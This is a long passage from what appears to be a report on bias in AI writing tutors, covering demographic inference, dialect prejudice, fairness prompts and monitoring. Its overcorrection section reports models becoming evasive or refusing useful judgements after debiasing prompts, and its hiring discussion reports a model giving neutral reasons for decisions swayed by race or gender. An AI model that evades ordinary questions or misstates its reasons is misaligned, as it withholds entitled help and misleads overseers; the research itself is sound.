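Lucía's paragraph is still in the input, and a model can infer a good deal about the writer from it. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o about 5,600 essays by US students in grades 6 to 12. They asked it to guess each writer's gender and whether the writer was a native English speaker, and allowed it to answer "uncertain".

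GPT-4o guessed the gender of only 8% of the writers, but 92% of those guesses were right. It guessed first language for 98.7% of them, with a reported accuracy of 81.8%. That sounds high, but about 90% of the writers were native speakers, so a program that always answered "native" would be right more often. (The paper's other scores fit better if "accuracy" here averages the success rates for the two groups. A constant answer would then score only 50%.)

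The clearest evidence comes from the essays on distance learning, because a quarter of their writers were non-native. GPT-4o's accuracy was 86%, against 75% for always answering "native". It can therefore detect some real differences, but in most schools it would also make many false guesses. Suppose it is right about 86% of each group, and 50 of a school's 1,000 students are non-native speakers. It would correctly identify 43 of them and wrongly label 133 native speakers as non-native. If a tutor gave the students labelled non-native grammar corrections instead of questions about their argument, most of the students affected would be native speakers.

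Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark the essays from 1 to 6. Among writers whose first language it had guessed correctly, its marks were on average 0.21 points further from the human marks for non-native writers than for native ones. Among the rest, its marks were further off for native writers, but only by 0.04 points. The guesses can't have caused the errors, because the researchers asked for guesses and marks in separate sessions. Essays with many language mistakes may be both easier to recognise as non-native and harder to mark.

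Content also gives away identity. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested models on CVs without names but with added details about languages and hobbies. The models still identified ethnicity almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.97 to 0.99 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). They relied mainly on the language details, and the score fell to 0.13 without them. They inferred gender mostly from hobbies. Because the researchers added these details, the scores show how revealing such details are, not how many real CVs or essays contain them. But if Lucía writes about her grandmother's radio show in her letter, deleting the show from the tutor's memory doesn't remove it from the prompt.

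Some cues are even smaller, such as the Italian word endings that changed the degrees recommended to students. In the essays that Du and colleagues used, only 0.84% of the words were gendered. A developer can't remove every cue of this kind and keep the essay intact.

It is less clear how much the remaining cues matter. They had little effect in Tan and colleagues' experiment, which is a good argument for removing labels even though some cues remain. Dialect may matter more than the other cues.

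### Prejudice against dialect

African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar and more than 30 million speakers. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) summarises Hofmann and colleagues' 2024 study, the best known on how language models respond to the dialect. They compared the adjectives that models associated with texts in African American English and in standard English. The associations with the dialect were more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded since the 1930s. When the prompt named the race, the associations were comparatively favourable. Larger models showed no less prejudice, and training on human feedback widened the gap between responses to the dialect and responses to the named race.

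Removing a race label may also remove whatever caution a model has learned to apply when it sees one, while the student's dialect can still affect its responses. A developer who deletes the race field and sees no more comments about "young Black leaders" might conclude too soon that the tutor is fair.

Newer experiments suggest that models don't treat dialect worse in every respect. Haq and Saldías had Gemma 3 12B and a small Qwen3 model complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the prompt included "I'm Black Male", but hardly ever refused when the request was in African American or Singaporean English. Their answers to the dialect requests were slightly closer to the original text but less filtered. However, the experiment used only one wording of the request in African American English, which began "Yo, I'ma need some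 help wif this", so the models could have been reacting to the casual tone as much as to the dialect.

Reasoning problems measure harm more directly because they have right answers. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 problems in maths, logic, programming and planning. GPT-4o solved 83.2% of the originals and 71.6% of the rewritten versions. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) repeated the comparison with a revised set of problems and newer models. GPT-5.5, reasoning step by step, solved 91.1% in standard English and 88.0% in African American English. On the maths problems alone, the gap was two points. The gap seems to have narrowed, but the changes to the problems make the two studies hard to compare.

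*The Dialect Tax* also found that, in nine open models, a probe of the model's internal activity could distinguish between problems written in the two varieties with about 99% accuracy or higher. This doesn't prove that the models use the information about dialect, but it is still available to them after a label is removed from the prompt.

These experiments tested whether models solve problems, but a tutor does more than that. A student who asks in dialect is probably somewhat more likely to get a wrong explanation. The experiments don't show whether she also gets less useful criticism of her own work, but a paired test with real student writing could.

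### Rewriting the student's text

A developer could go further and have another model rewrite the student's text in standard English before the tutor reads it. This hides style fairly well. In *I Am No One* (2026), software that tried to identify a text's author had an F1 score of 66 out of 100 on the original texts, 53 after ordinary paraphrasing and 26 after rewriting designed to disguise the author's style. Hiding who wrote a text is a different task from hiding which group the writer belongs to, but rewriting would presumably remove the dialect and the verb endings too.

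Rewriting is worse at hiding content. *Beyond PII* (2025) tested whether rewriting could prevent a model from inferring personal traits. ChatGPT's rewrites succeeded for half of the texts. A tool that finds and replaces personal details succeeded for 24%, and for 12% when it made the details more abstract. That tool was designed to remove identifying details, not to prevent inference. A rewrite only works if it changes whatever made the inference possible. One participant cut "career-wise" from a comment about an MBA, but the comment still revealed the writer's level of education.

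The best result for rewriting comes from questions about privacy policies. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems* (Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two model roles. The first translates the question into standard English, and the second answers it. The first then compares the answer with the original question and can send it back for revision. With GPT-4o-mini, the largest gap between dialects fell from 0.093 to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1.

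Translation can't be the whole explanation, because the score for questions already in standard English also rose, from 0.394 to 0.601. The second role's expert instructions and the chance to revise probably helped with all the questions. The dialect questions came from software that applies grammatical rules, so they may be easier to translate than real speech. The translator also receives a description of the user's dialect, so a tutoring company that copied the design would have to find out each student's dialect, which is the kind of label it was trying to remove.

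In a simpler version that did less well, Lin and colleagues told models to rephrase each problem in standard English before solving it. This helped, but the models still did worse on the dialect problems than they had on the standard English ones without rephrasing. The longer replies also cost more.

For a tutor, the bigger difficulty is that it is supposed to teach from the student's own words. The rewriter would correct both verb endings in Lucía's paragraph before the tutor saw it, so the tutor couldn't help her with them even if she asked. The rewriter might also supply the missing reason, and the tutor would then praise an argument she never made. It can also change the meaning. In African American English, "he be working" means that he works regularly, so changing it to "he is working" in a word problem changes the facts of the problem.

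Rewriting a student's prompt can treat her dialect as an error. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) argues that translating the input "erases the dialect" and leaves the bias against it in place. The paper cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful. Even if the student never saw the rewritten copy, the tutor's comments would refer to sentences she hadn't written. If she had given a character in a story her grandfather's way of speaking, for example, she would get feedback on a version without it.

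The same researchers tried changing the model instead. They adjusted its internal activity in a direction that corresponds to African American English, then had it choose between two continuations of a text in that dialect. Phi-4, one of six open models, chose the continuation in the same dialect 58% of the time, up from 39%. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have. It also makes replies match the student's dialect, which a student may not want from a tutor.

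Rewriting is easier to defend as a testing tool. *Content vs. Form* (2026) proposes having language models rewrite essays in several styles to measure how much of the score gap between richer and poorer students comes from content and how much from style. A tutor's developer could adapt this by submitting each essay in its original and standardised forms and counting how often the tutor asks for a missing reason. If it asks more often about the standardised version, the original wording is drawing its feedback away from the argument. People would first have to check that the rewriting had not changed the argument.

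If the test finds a problem, the tutor could make two requests, one for comments on the argument of a rewritten copy and one for comments on the language of the original. This preserves the student's text, but it costs more and still works only if the rewriter doesn't improve the argument.

### Support without the label

Deleting "learning disability" or "English learner" from the prompt can also deprive a student of help they are entitled to. Tan and colleagues warn that a tutor that openly adapts to students may be better than one that is "blind" to them.

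Much of this support doesn't require giving the model information about the student. Software can offer a read-aloud button, a glossary, a larger font or extra time without mentioning them in the prompt. When the model has to act, the prompt can state the action, such as "define academic words the first time you use them", and leave out the reason. This instruction is still a weak cue to the student's identity, because students who need definitions are more likely to be English learners. But it is much more specific than the label, and it describes what the model should do.

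Someone has to turn each support plan into such settings before the labels are removed. A setting for short sentences, for example, should apply only to what the tutor writes. Without these settings, students with disabilities will lose support because of a measure meant to protect them.

### Group data for auditors

A company that collects no group data can't check whether its tutor treats groups differently. Yang and colleagues could find the larger marking errors for some non-native writers only because the essays came with a record of each writer's first language.

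The solution is to keep conversations separate from data about students' groups. The tutor's software stores each conversation under a pseudonym, and a second database links the pseudonyms to groups. Auditors can combine the two for a specific check, but the tutor and the people who write its prompts can't open the second database. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026) used part of this design to prepare its data for release. The researchers gave each student a permanent pseudonym, so others could follow the same student over time, and automatically removed names, email addresses and file paths.

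The design makes several demands:

- Someone outside the product team has to control the link between pseudonyms and groups. Otherwise it may sooner or later become an input for personalisation.
- The group data has to be accurate and current, which is a particular problem for English learners, whose status changes.
- Scoring should still be blind, so the auditors who combine the two databases can't also be the scorers.
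- Auditors need a minimum group size for publishing results. A figure for the only two Native American students in a grade would reveal how the tutor treated each of them, and would say little about bias.

A company that avoids all this by guessing students' groups from their names or writing can miss most of a real gap between the groups. In the invented school above, 133 of the 176 students guessed to be non-native speakers are native speakers, so a real gap of ten percentage points between native and non-native speakers would look like a gap of about two.

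Guesses about race can be even less useful. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Claude guessed authors' race from their posts with 79% accuracy, but 79% of the authors were White. It recognised 96% of the White authors and did about as well as chance on everyone else. Names work better, but the human coder for *Who Gets Counted?* could not determine the race of 63 of the 300 academics, even with access to public profiles. An audit based on such guesses would be least reliable for the students it was meant to protect.

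## Instructing the model to treat students fairly

After the labels are removed, the prompt still contains Lucía's own paragraph and whatever it reveals about her. A developer who can't remove a cue can instead tell the model how to respond to it. An instruction takes only a few lines of text, and developers can use one even with a commercial model whose internals they can't change. The table gives invented wording for a writing tutor.

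| Kind of instruction | Sample wording | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore identity | "Give the feedback you would give if you had only this paragraph and no information about the student." | A label can't affect the reply if the model sets it aside |
| Avoid stereotypes | "Don't assume anything about a student's English, family or interests from a name or a label." | A specific warning is easier to follow than a general one |
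| Follow a fixed rubric | "Make three comments. At least two must be about reasons, evidence or structure." | Every student gets the same minimum, whatever the model has inferred |
| Draft, check and revise | "Draft your feedback. Would another student with this paragraph get the same? If not, revise it." | A model may recognise a bias in a finished text that it didn't avoid while writing |
| Imitate balanced examples | Sample replies that ask students with and without a label equally demanding questions | An example can show what a description leaves vague |
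| Take the role of a fair teacher | "You are a teacher who holds every student to the same high standard." | The role may make the model write as such teachers do |

Instructions to ignore identity or avoid stereotypes tell the model what not to do but don't specify what feedback the student should get. A tutor could obey both by never mentioning Lucía's background and still not ask for the reason missing from her work. A fixed rubric addresses that omission, and anyone can check whether a reply follows it without knowing anything about the student. However, if the rubric requires two comments and a paragraph has only one problem, the model may invent another, so the prompt should allow fewer comments when the work doesn't need more.

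An instruction to ignore identity can also cancel help that a student has asked for. *From Prompts to Policy*, a conference abstract from 2026, argues for "difference-aware" prompts that take account of students' languages and needs. It reports that such prompts reduced "bias amplification" by over 20% for multilingual learners, but it doesn't define that measure or name the models, so the figure is mainly a reason to test such prompts properly. A tutor's prompt can avoid this problem by telling the model to follow the student's support settings and to infer nothing else about the student from them.

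There is little evidence that telling a model to act as a fair teacher reduces bias. The four models in Tan and colleagues' experiment were already playing a middle school English teacher when the labels changed their feedback. Adding "fair" to the role might help, but none of the studies below tests that change on its own.

At least one paper, *Bias after Prompting* (2025), tested balanced examples on sentences where a model must work out which person a pronoun refers to. The prompt included three worked examples: one that fits a stereotype about an occupation, one that contradicts it, and one where the right answer is "Unknown". Llama 3 8B still gave biased answers with this prompt, and mostly more biased ones when the sentence was ambiguous. Essay feedback resembles the ambiguous sentences because many different comments could be right.

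### Simple tests and realistic ones

The best results for fairness instructions come from an older model, Claude 2.0. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes it, tested it for *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They gave it 70 yes-or-no questions about hypothetical people, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship, and asked each one for every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, 9,450 questions in all. Without a fairness instruction, the model was more likely to say yes to women, non-binary people and people who weren't white than to a white man of 60. It was less likely to say yes to older people.

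The researchers then added sentences to the end of each question. In one version, they told the model that discrimination was illegal. In another, they explained that the profile included personal details only because of a technical quirk, and asked the model to decide as if those details had been removed. Both versions cut the average discrimination score to about 0.15. The score is a difference in log-odds, so 0.15 would raise a 50% chance of a yes to about 54%. The new decisions also correlated with the original ones at about 0.92. This matters because, as Tamkin and colleagues point out, a model could also eliminate discrimination by giving everyone the same answer.

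However, rewriting the questions in other styles, for example with more emotional language, changed the score about as much as changing the instruction did. Each question was also only a paragraph long, while a tutor's prompt may contain a lesson plan, a rubric and twenty earlier messages.

Adding company details to hiring prompts led models to show bias despite anti-bias instructions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on CVs that differed only in signs of the applicant's race or gender. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In short prompts, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added a real company's name, location and description of its culture. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and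 Gemini 2.5 Flash all developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points when the company was Meta. Averaged over the four instructions, the largest gap was 12 points, and the gaps consistently favoured Black and female applicants.

Small changes to the task had effects that were hard to predict. The racial gap disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the company's statements about diversity made little difference.

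All of these figures come from prompts with an anti-bias instruction, so they measure the bias that remained with it in place. No run left the instruction out, so it may have reduced a larger gap, had no effect, or helped create the gap by drawing attention to race. The figures also show that a near-zero gap in a short test is weak evidence about a longer prompt, so developers should test a fairness instruction inside the tutor's complete prompt, with the real lesson material and conversation history.

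*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a later hiring study, compared two anti-bias prompts with an ordinary prompt and found that neither consistently reduced bias. They worked best on recommended pay, where the bias favoured men, but didn't remove it even there. They also made the models less likely to hire candidates.

Karvonen and Marks got better results by editing the internal activity of open models to neutralise signals of race and gender, which kept the gaps below 2.5 points.

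### Overcorrection

A model warned about bias may become so cautious that it stops giving useful answers. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* with a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. Each question comes in two forms. In an invented example, a boy and a girl take a maths test and the model is asked who failed. The right answer is "Unknown" if the text doesn't include that information, and the boy if the text includes the fact that he failed. In the second case, "Unknown" is an evasion.

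The researchers tried three kinds of debiasing prompt. One asked the model to answer and then reconsider, a method from *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models* (2024). Another added a short phrase about bias, and the third asked for step-by-step reasoning about it. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave these results:

| Prompt | Right when the text is unclear | Right when the text is clear | "Unknown" when the text is clear |
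|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 78.6% | 89.1% | 7.1% |
| Answer, then reconsider | 87.4% | 64.7% | 30.9% |
| Added phrase | 93.2% | 52.7% | 44.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 98.0% | 71.5% | 26.8% |

All three prompts improved the model's answers when it lacked information but made them worse when it had enough. A test that used only the unclear questions would have made every prompt look successful. The standard bias score can also hide the damage, because it excludes "Unknown" answers from the calculation of how often a model chooses the stereotype. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may be less evasive.

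A tutor can be evasive even without an "Unknown" button. It might call Lucía's paragraph thoughtful and ask how she feels about it, or leave her verb endings uncorrected because correcting an English learner looks like stereotyping. She would then miss help that her writing shows she needs. Overcorrecting for bias can also reverse a gap, for example if the tutor starts asking English learners for evidence more often than other students.

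Yang and colleagues also tested whether models can recognise bias, an ability that any instruction to draft, check and revise depends on. Llama 2 7B Chat was good at identifying biased answers, but it also called more than 90% of the unbiased ones biased. A tutor with such a checker would revise nearly everything, including a fair request for a reason. Newer models may do much better. A developer can test a checker on feedback that people have already sorted into fair and unfair, counting how often it flags fair feedback and how often it misses unfair feedback.

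Checking can also miss real bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender. The model never mentioned either in its written reasoning. If a model gives a neutral reason for a biased choice, rereading that reason probably won't reveal the bias. The tutor's checker also has no reply to Emily to compare with the reply to Lucía.

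### Tests with students' work

The studies in education are closer to tutoring, but most don't compare results with and without the instruction. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* used 60 answers that the researchers wrote in maths, programming and essay writing. They then made three more versions of each answer, one with grammar mistakes, one with slang and one with non-native phrasing. They told two open models to judge only the content, with sentences such as "Do NOT penalize for informal language or non-standard English."

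The essays still lost marks. Llama 3.3 70B deducted an average of 1.90 points out of 10 from the informal versions and 1.35 from the non-native ones, while Qwen 2.5 72B deducted 1.20 and 0.90. The maths and programming answers lost little or nothing.

The paper treats this as a failure of prompting, but the researchers didn't run the test without the instruction, so the penalty without it might have been three points or the same. The answers were also artificial, and an argument rewritten in slang may lose some precision as well as formality. The experiment does show that telling these models to ignore style wasn't enough to make them do so.

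A study of maths marking did compare two prompts. In 2025, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues, in *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, took 394 real answers that each contained a feature of African American English, such as "they is" or "I done it". They made a copy of each with only that feature changed to standard English. GPT-4o marked both versions from 0 to 4, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that described the dialect and told the model not to mark students down for it. The average marks were:

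| Prompt | Original answer | Dialect feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| With the dialect instruction | 1.70 | 1.67 |

Changing the prompt affected marks far more than changing the dialect feature. Both versions of the answers got higher marks with the instruction. The gap between them was not statistically significant with either prompt, so there was no clear bias for the instruction to remove.

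The higher marks may come from a more lenient rubric and have nothing to do with dialect. The ordinary prompt reserved full marks for work "with complete explanation or justification", and the second prompt omitted this requirement. That change would raise the marks in both columns, as happened here. Siedahmed and colleagues report a slightly larger rise for the original answers (0.34 against 0.26), which might be a small effect of the instruction. To find out, they would need to change the instruction and keep the rubric the same.

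The study could also have missed a modest dialect penalty. Many of the altered answers still contained other dialect features and typing errors. The paper describes its tests as paired, but the margin of error for the gap is about as wide as an unpaired test would give.

The same paper summarises earlier work on essays that is more relevant to feedback. In that work, researchers described African American English to GPT-4 and asked it to treat the essays as if the students had been told to write in their own voice. This reduced the bias in its feedback but didn't eliminate it.

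The highest scores come from a chatbot that advises engineering students. *Bias-Aware AI Chatbot for Engineering Advising at the University of Maryland* (Kartholy, Panchal and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 9.76 out of 10 for accuracy, 9.56 for relevance and 9.60 for personalisation, and a bias rate of 0%. The researchers credit careful prompting, but they scored the 75 answers themselves and didn't test the chatbot without the anti-bias instructions.

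The bias rate is even less informative than the scores. The team searched the replies for patterns such as a mention of a group followed by "typically" or "usually", but the prompt had told the model to avoid those words. The search therefore mostly checked whether the model had obeyed that rule. A chatbot that politely steered women away from electrical engineering without generalizing about them as a group would also have scored 0%. Only eight of the questions disclosed anything about the student's identity, and none had a matching version with a different identity.

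Researchers in computing education have begun to compare fairness prompts for generating teaching material, but that work is preliminary. No published study appears to have run a paired test of a tutor before and after adding a fairness instruction. Zhao and colleagues tested whole conversations and Tan and colleagues tested feedback, but neither group tried such an instruction. Developers who want to know whether a fairness instruction works in their own tutor will have to test it themselves, with and without the instruction.

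### A before-and-after test

Suppose a developer counts how often a tutor makes at least one substantive comment, meaning a comment about reasons, evidence or structure. The developer tests 600 essays with an English learner label and 600 other essays without it, then adds a fixed-rubric instruction and repeats the test with new essays. The results are invented:

| | No label | English learner | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
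|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the instruction | 62% | 50% | 12 points | 6.4 to 17.6 |
| After the instruction | 60% | 55% | 5 points | −0.6 to 10.6 |

For two separate groups of *n* essays with shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the gap is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*)

After the instruction, the standard error of the gap is √(0.24 ÷ 600 + 0.2475 ÷ 600), or about 2.85 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.6 points on either side of the 5-point gap.

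The best estimate of the remaining bias is still 5 points. The interval now includes zero, but it also includes a gap of 10 points, almost as large as the original, so the result doesn't show that the instruction removed the bias.

The developer can't yet be sure that the instruction helped at all. The gap shrank by 7 points, but both gaps are uncertain, and the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.9 to 14.9. Comparing "significant before" with "not significant after" hides this uncertainty because it doesn't test the change.

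Pairing could make the test more precise. Suppose the tutor sees the same 600 essays with and without the label. For 45% of the essays it makes a substantive comment on both copies, for 15% only on the unlabelled copy, for 10% only on the labelled copy, and for the rest on neither. The tutor still comments substantively on 60% of the unlabelled copies and 55% of the labelled ones, but the interval for the gap narrows to between 1 and 9 points. The developer would then have good evidence that some bias remains. Pairing helps here because the two copies of an essay usually get the same result, and it would help little if the tutor's comments depended mostly on chance.

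To show that the remaining gap is small, the developer has to decide beforehand how large a gap would be acceptable. If the limit is 3 points, the whole interval must lie between −3 and +3. If a quarter of the pairs differ, that takes more than 1,000 pairs, even when the observed gap is zero.

### Closing a gap by teaching everyone worse

In the invented results, the gap fell by 7 points. English learners gained 5 of those points, and the other students lost the remaining 2. That loss could be chance, but it points to a danger in judging an instruction by the gap alone. These are some other ways the same test could have ended:

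| Outcome | No label | English learner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the better teaching | 62% | 62% | 0 |
| Levelling down | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Overcorrection | 55% | 63% | −8 |

Levelling down means closing a gap by giving the better-treated group less. It satisfies a standard of identical treatment, but it does nothing for Lucía and takes useful questions away from Emily. A developer should therefore set a minimum for each group as well as a limit on the gap, and check that the substantive comments are correct and not just there to fill a quota.

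Small models have produced extreme versions of this. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B decide on university applications from invented students whose names suggested their race, then added different fairness instructions to the prompt. Their bias score is 0 if every applicant gets the same decision whatever the name, and 50 if every applicant would be admitted with a name from two of the four racial groups and rejected with a name from the other two. The admission rates below are calculated from the changes in acceptance rates that the paper reports.

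| Added sentence | Gemma: bias score | Gemma: admitted | Llama: bias score | Llama: admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 55% | 14.2 | 52% |
| Do not discriminate | 19.6 | 30% | 0.9 | 99% |
| Do not discriminate, it is illegal and unethical | 23.1 | 42% | 0.1 | Almost 100% |
| It is very important that demographics do not influence this | 5.5 | 4% | 0.0 | 100% |
| We do not support affirmative action | 0.0 | 0% | 16.5 | 80% |

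Gemma got a perfect fairness score by rejecting every applicant and Llama got one by admitting them all, so neither was useful for choosing students. A tutor that criticised no student's argument, or praised every student's, would have the same problem.

The same request not to discriminate increased Gemma's bias, while it nearly eliminated both Llama's bias and its ability to tell applicants apart. These are very small models, and I expect a current commercial model to follow such a request more sensibly. Still, a sentence similar to the one about illegality that worked well with Claude 2.0 made Gemma's bias worse.

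### Long conversations and new models

A fairness instruction might also lose its effect during a conversation. It normally comes at the beginning of the input, so after thirty messages, thousands of words separate it from the reply the model is writing. Those words include the tutor's own earlier replies, and if the first few gave Lucía only grammar corrections, the model may continue the pattern. This is plausible, but the studies described here don't measure it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that longer, interactive dialogues could change their results.

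A developer can use stored transcripts to test whether the instruction's effect fades, by cutting each conversation after the student's second, tenth and thirtieth messages and running the paired test at each point. If the gap grows as the conversation gets longer, the software can repeat the instruction just before each new reply. Repeating a short rule about substantive comments adds little cost. Draft-check-revise costs more because every reply takes extra steps. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, also warn that repeatedly rewriting prompts lengthens the input and raises costs in long conversations.

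An instruction that worked in testing can fail when the model changes. In the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, gaps in interview rates reached 15 percentage points for some combinations of model, context and anti-bias instruction, so a good result for one combination is weak evidence about another. The developer should keep the test essays and run them again whenever the model or the prompt changes, both with and without the instruction. A newer model may no longer need the instruction, and wording that offset the old model's bias could make the new one overcorrect.

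## How to monitor a tutor while students use it

Stored tests can show whether a new model has brought back an old bias, but they contain only the prompts and labels that the developer thought of. Students will write other things, so someone also has to examine what the tutor does in real use. A reader can spot a stereotype in one transcript, but a disparity like the one between Lucía and Emily is harder to detect because it appears only across many transcripts, and most safeguards check one message or one conversation at a time.

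### What each safeguard can detect

A moderation filter flags or blocks individual messages that it scores as harmful. *Designing Safe and Relevant Generative Chats for Math Learning* (Levonian, Henkel and colleagues, 2025) describes one in Rori, a WhatsApp maths tutor that mainly serves low-income middle-school students in four African countries. The team added a short conversation with GPT-3.5 about how practice improves ability. A list of swear words and OpenAI's moderation model checked every message from the students and from GPT-3.5. Between February and May 2024, 8,168 students took part, and the filter flagged fewer than 8 in 10,000 of their messages. The team agreed that every flagged message deserved a correction. The only high-risk alert was a false alarm for self-harm, triggered by a message that contained violent language but no sign of self-harm.

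The tutor's own messages never scored above 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1. These low scores suggest that the tutor wasn't abusive, but they don't measure bias. The filter checks for harassment, hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and "check your verb endings" would score near zero whoever received it. In *SAFETUTORS*, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) argue that toxic content isn't the main danger in tutoring. In their example, a student asks whether *x* = 2 solves 3*x* + 5 = 20, and the tutor answers that *x* = 5 and writes out the derivation. The reply is correct and polite, but it leaves the student nothing to do. A tutor could give such replies mostly to English learners without setting off a filter.

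Filters also miss things they are meant to catch. Levonian and colleagues read 100 random conversations from an earlier classroom trial and found no misses. In the larger deployment, they looked at 48 conversations with a message that scored at least 0.1 but below the threshold for a flag. In 40 of them, a student had written something that called for caution or a correction. GPT-3.5 responded suitably in 37 and let the remark pass in the other three.

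False alarms can also affect some groups of students more than others. When Rori's filter flags a student's message as low-risk, the software drops the message and prompts the student for a more appropriate one. After a high-risk flag, it stops replying until a person has reviewed the conversation. Older toxicity filters often flagged harmless African American English as abusive, and a filter with that fault would deny help to students who write in the dialect. No published study appears to give false-alarm rates by dialect for a filter in a working tutor. A developer can estimate these rates by running harmless student messages through the filter, both as originally written and rewritten in standard English. Flags are so rare that detecting even a doubling in the rate would take tens of thousands of messages, so comparing the filter's scores is more practical than comparing its flags.

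Student complaints can reveal a stereotype, and any complaint about one should go straight to a person. But Lucía can't complain about a question she never saw. Groups may also differ in how readily they complain, so a count of complaints by group is a poor measure of bias. Ratings are even less informative. In Rori's classroom trial, students gave fewer than five stars to 16 of 252 conversations, and the researchers read those 16 and found no clear difference from the five-star ones.

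A teacher who reads transcripts can spot a stereotype or a wrong explanation, and may remember that Lucía's last two letters also lacked a reason. But the teacher also knows that Lucía is an English learner, and may therefore find a list of grammar corrections natural. There seem to be no published error rates for teachers who look for bias in tutoring transcripts. Experts sometimes disagree even on simpler questions. In *Cognitive Engagement in GenAI Tutor Conversations* (Weatherholtz, Hill and colleagues, 2025), two experts judged whether students in about 100 Khanmigo conversations were mostly passive, active or constructive (adding ideas of their own). They agreed on 85–93% of the conversations, depending on the label.

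An LLM judge can read every conversation. In the same study, GPT-4o agreed with one of the experts on 87–94% of 344 conversations, and the researchers then ran it on about 200,000. That is accurate enough to compare common behaviours, provided the judge's errors don't differ by group, but not for rare events. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 contains a stereotype, and that a judge flags 90% of these but also 1% of the other replies. In 100,000 replies it would flag 90 stereotypes and 999 harmless replies, so only about 8% of its flags would be right, and people would have to check them all.

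### A monitoring routine

No single safeguard finds both stereotypes and disparities, so a developer needs a routine that combines them:

1. Log each complete input and reply, not just the visible chat, with the date and the versions of the model and prompt.
2. Draw a random sample of whole conversations each month, with extra ones from small groups.
3. Score the same teaching behaviours as in the tests before release, without showing the scorer the student's group.
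4. Compare groups on the same kind of task and request.
5. Replay real prompts with only the identity cue changed.
6. Rerun the full set of tests whenever the model or the prompt changes.
7. Send the findings to a named person who can rewrite the prompt, switch off a feature or go back to the previous model.

The sample has to be random to show how often something happens. Rori's team built dashboards of the most recent and the riskiest conversations, which is the right way to find a child in danger, but conversations chosen for risk aren't representative of the rest.

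Sampling whole conversations matters because a tutor can start well and get worse. When Hazra and colleagues tested 11 models, pedagogical failures rose from an average of 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in longer conversations. The student messages in those conversations gradually steered the tutor towards bad teaching, so ordinary students would probably see far fewer failures. Still, a monitor that scores isolated replies could miss most of this decline.

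A developer who uses another company's model may not be told about every change to it. Sending the same small set of prompts every week can help detect unannounced changes. If the replies suddenly become longer, or the tutor asks for reasons half as often, the developer should run the full tests.

The person who receives the findings should decide in advance how large a gap requires action and how often to test for one. Suppose a dashboard tests each week's new conversations for a gap at the usual 5% threshold. If the tutor is fair, the chance of at least one false alarm over 36 school weeks is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. After a few false alarms, people will stop looking at the dashboard. It is better to run one formal comparison per term and use the weekly figures only to check for sudden changes.

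### How many conversations it takes

For two groups of equal size, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the 5% threshold requires about

*n* = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

conversations in each group. If one group is far larger than the other, the smaller one needs only about half as many, because the larger group's average is almost exact.

| Difference (*d*) | Meaning for a behaviour in about half of conversations | Needed per group, equal groups | Needed in the smaller group, other group very large |
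|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 points | 1,570 | 785 |
| 0.2 | 10 points | 390 | 196 |
| 0.5 | 25 points | 63 | 32 |

These figures assume that every conversation comes from a different student. In a real school each student has many, and they resemble one another because the same person writes them. If each student has *m* conversations and ρ measures how alike they are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), the conversations carry only as much information as

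(number of students × *m*) ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Take an invented school with 20 English learners and 400 other students, each with 20 conversations a term, and let ρ be 0.2. The English learners' 400 conversations are then worth about 83, and the other students' 8,000 are worth about 1,667. The smallest difference the school has an 80% chance of detecting is

2.8 × √(1/83 + 1/1,667) = 0.31

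or about 16 percentage points for a behaviour in half of conversations. The tutor could ask these English learners for a reason in 50% of conversations and everyone else in 60%, and the school would probably not notice.

Collecting more conversations from the same students hardly helps. Even with unlimited conversations per student, the smallest detectable difference would fall only to 0.29, because 20 students may differ from their classmates for many reasons besides their language. If a school finds no gap in its own data, that is therefore only weak evidence that none exists. Detecting smaller differences requires more students. Ten such schools together could detect a difference of 0.1, so the company that runs the tutor can find disparities that none of its customers can find alone.

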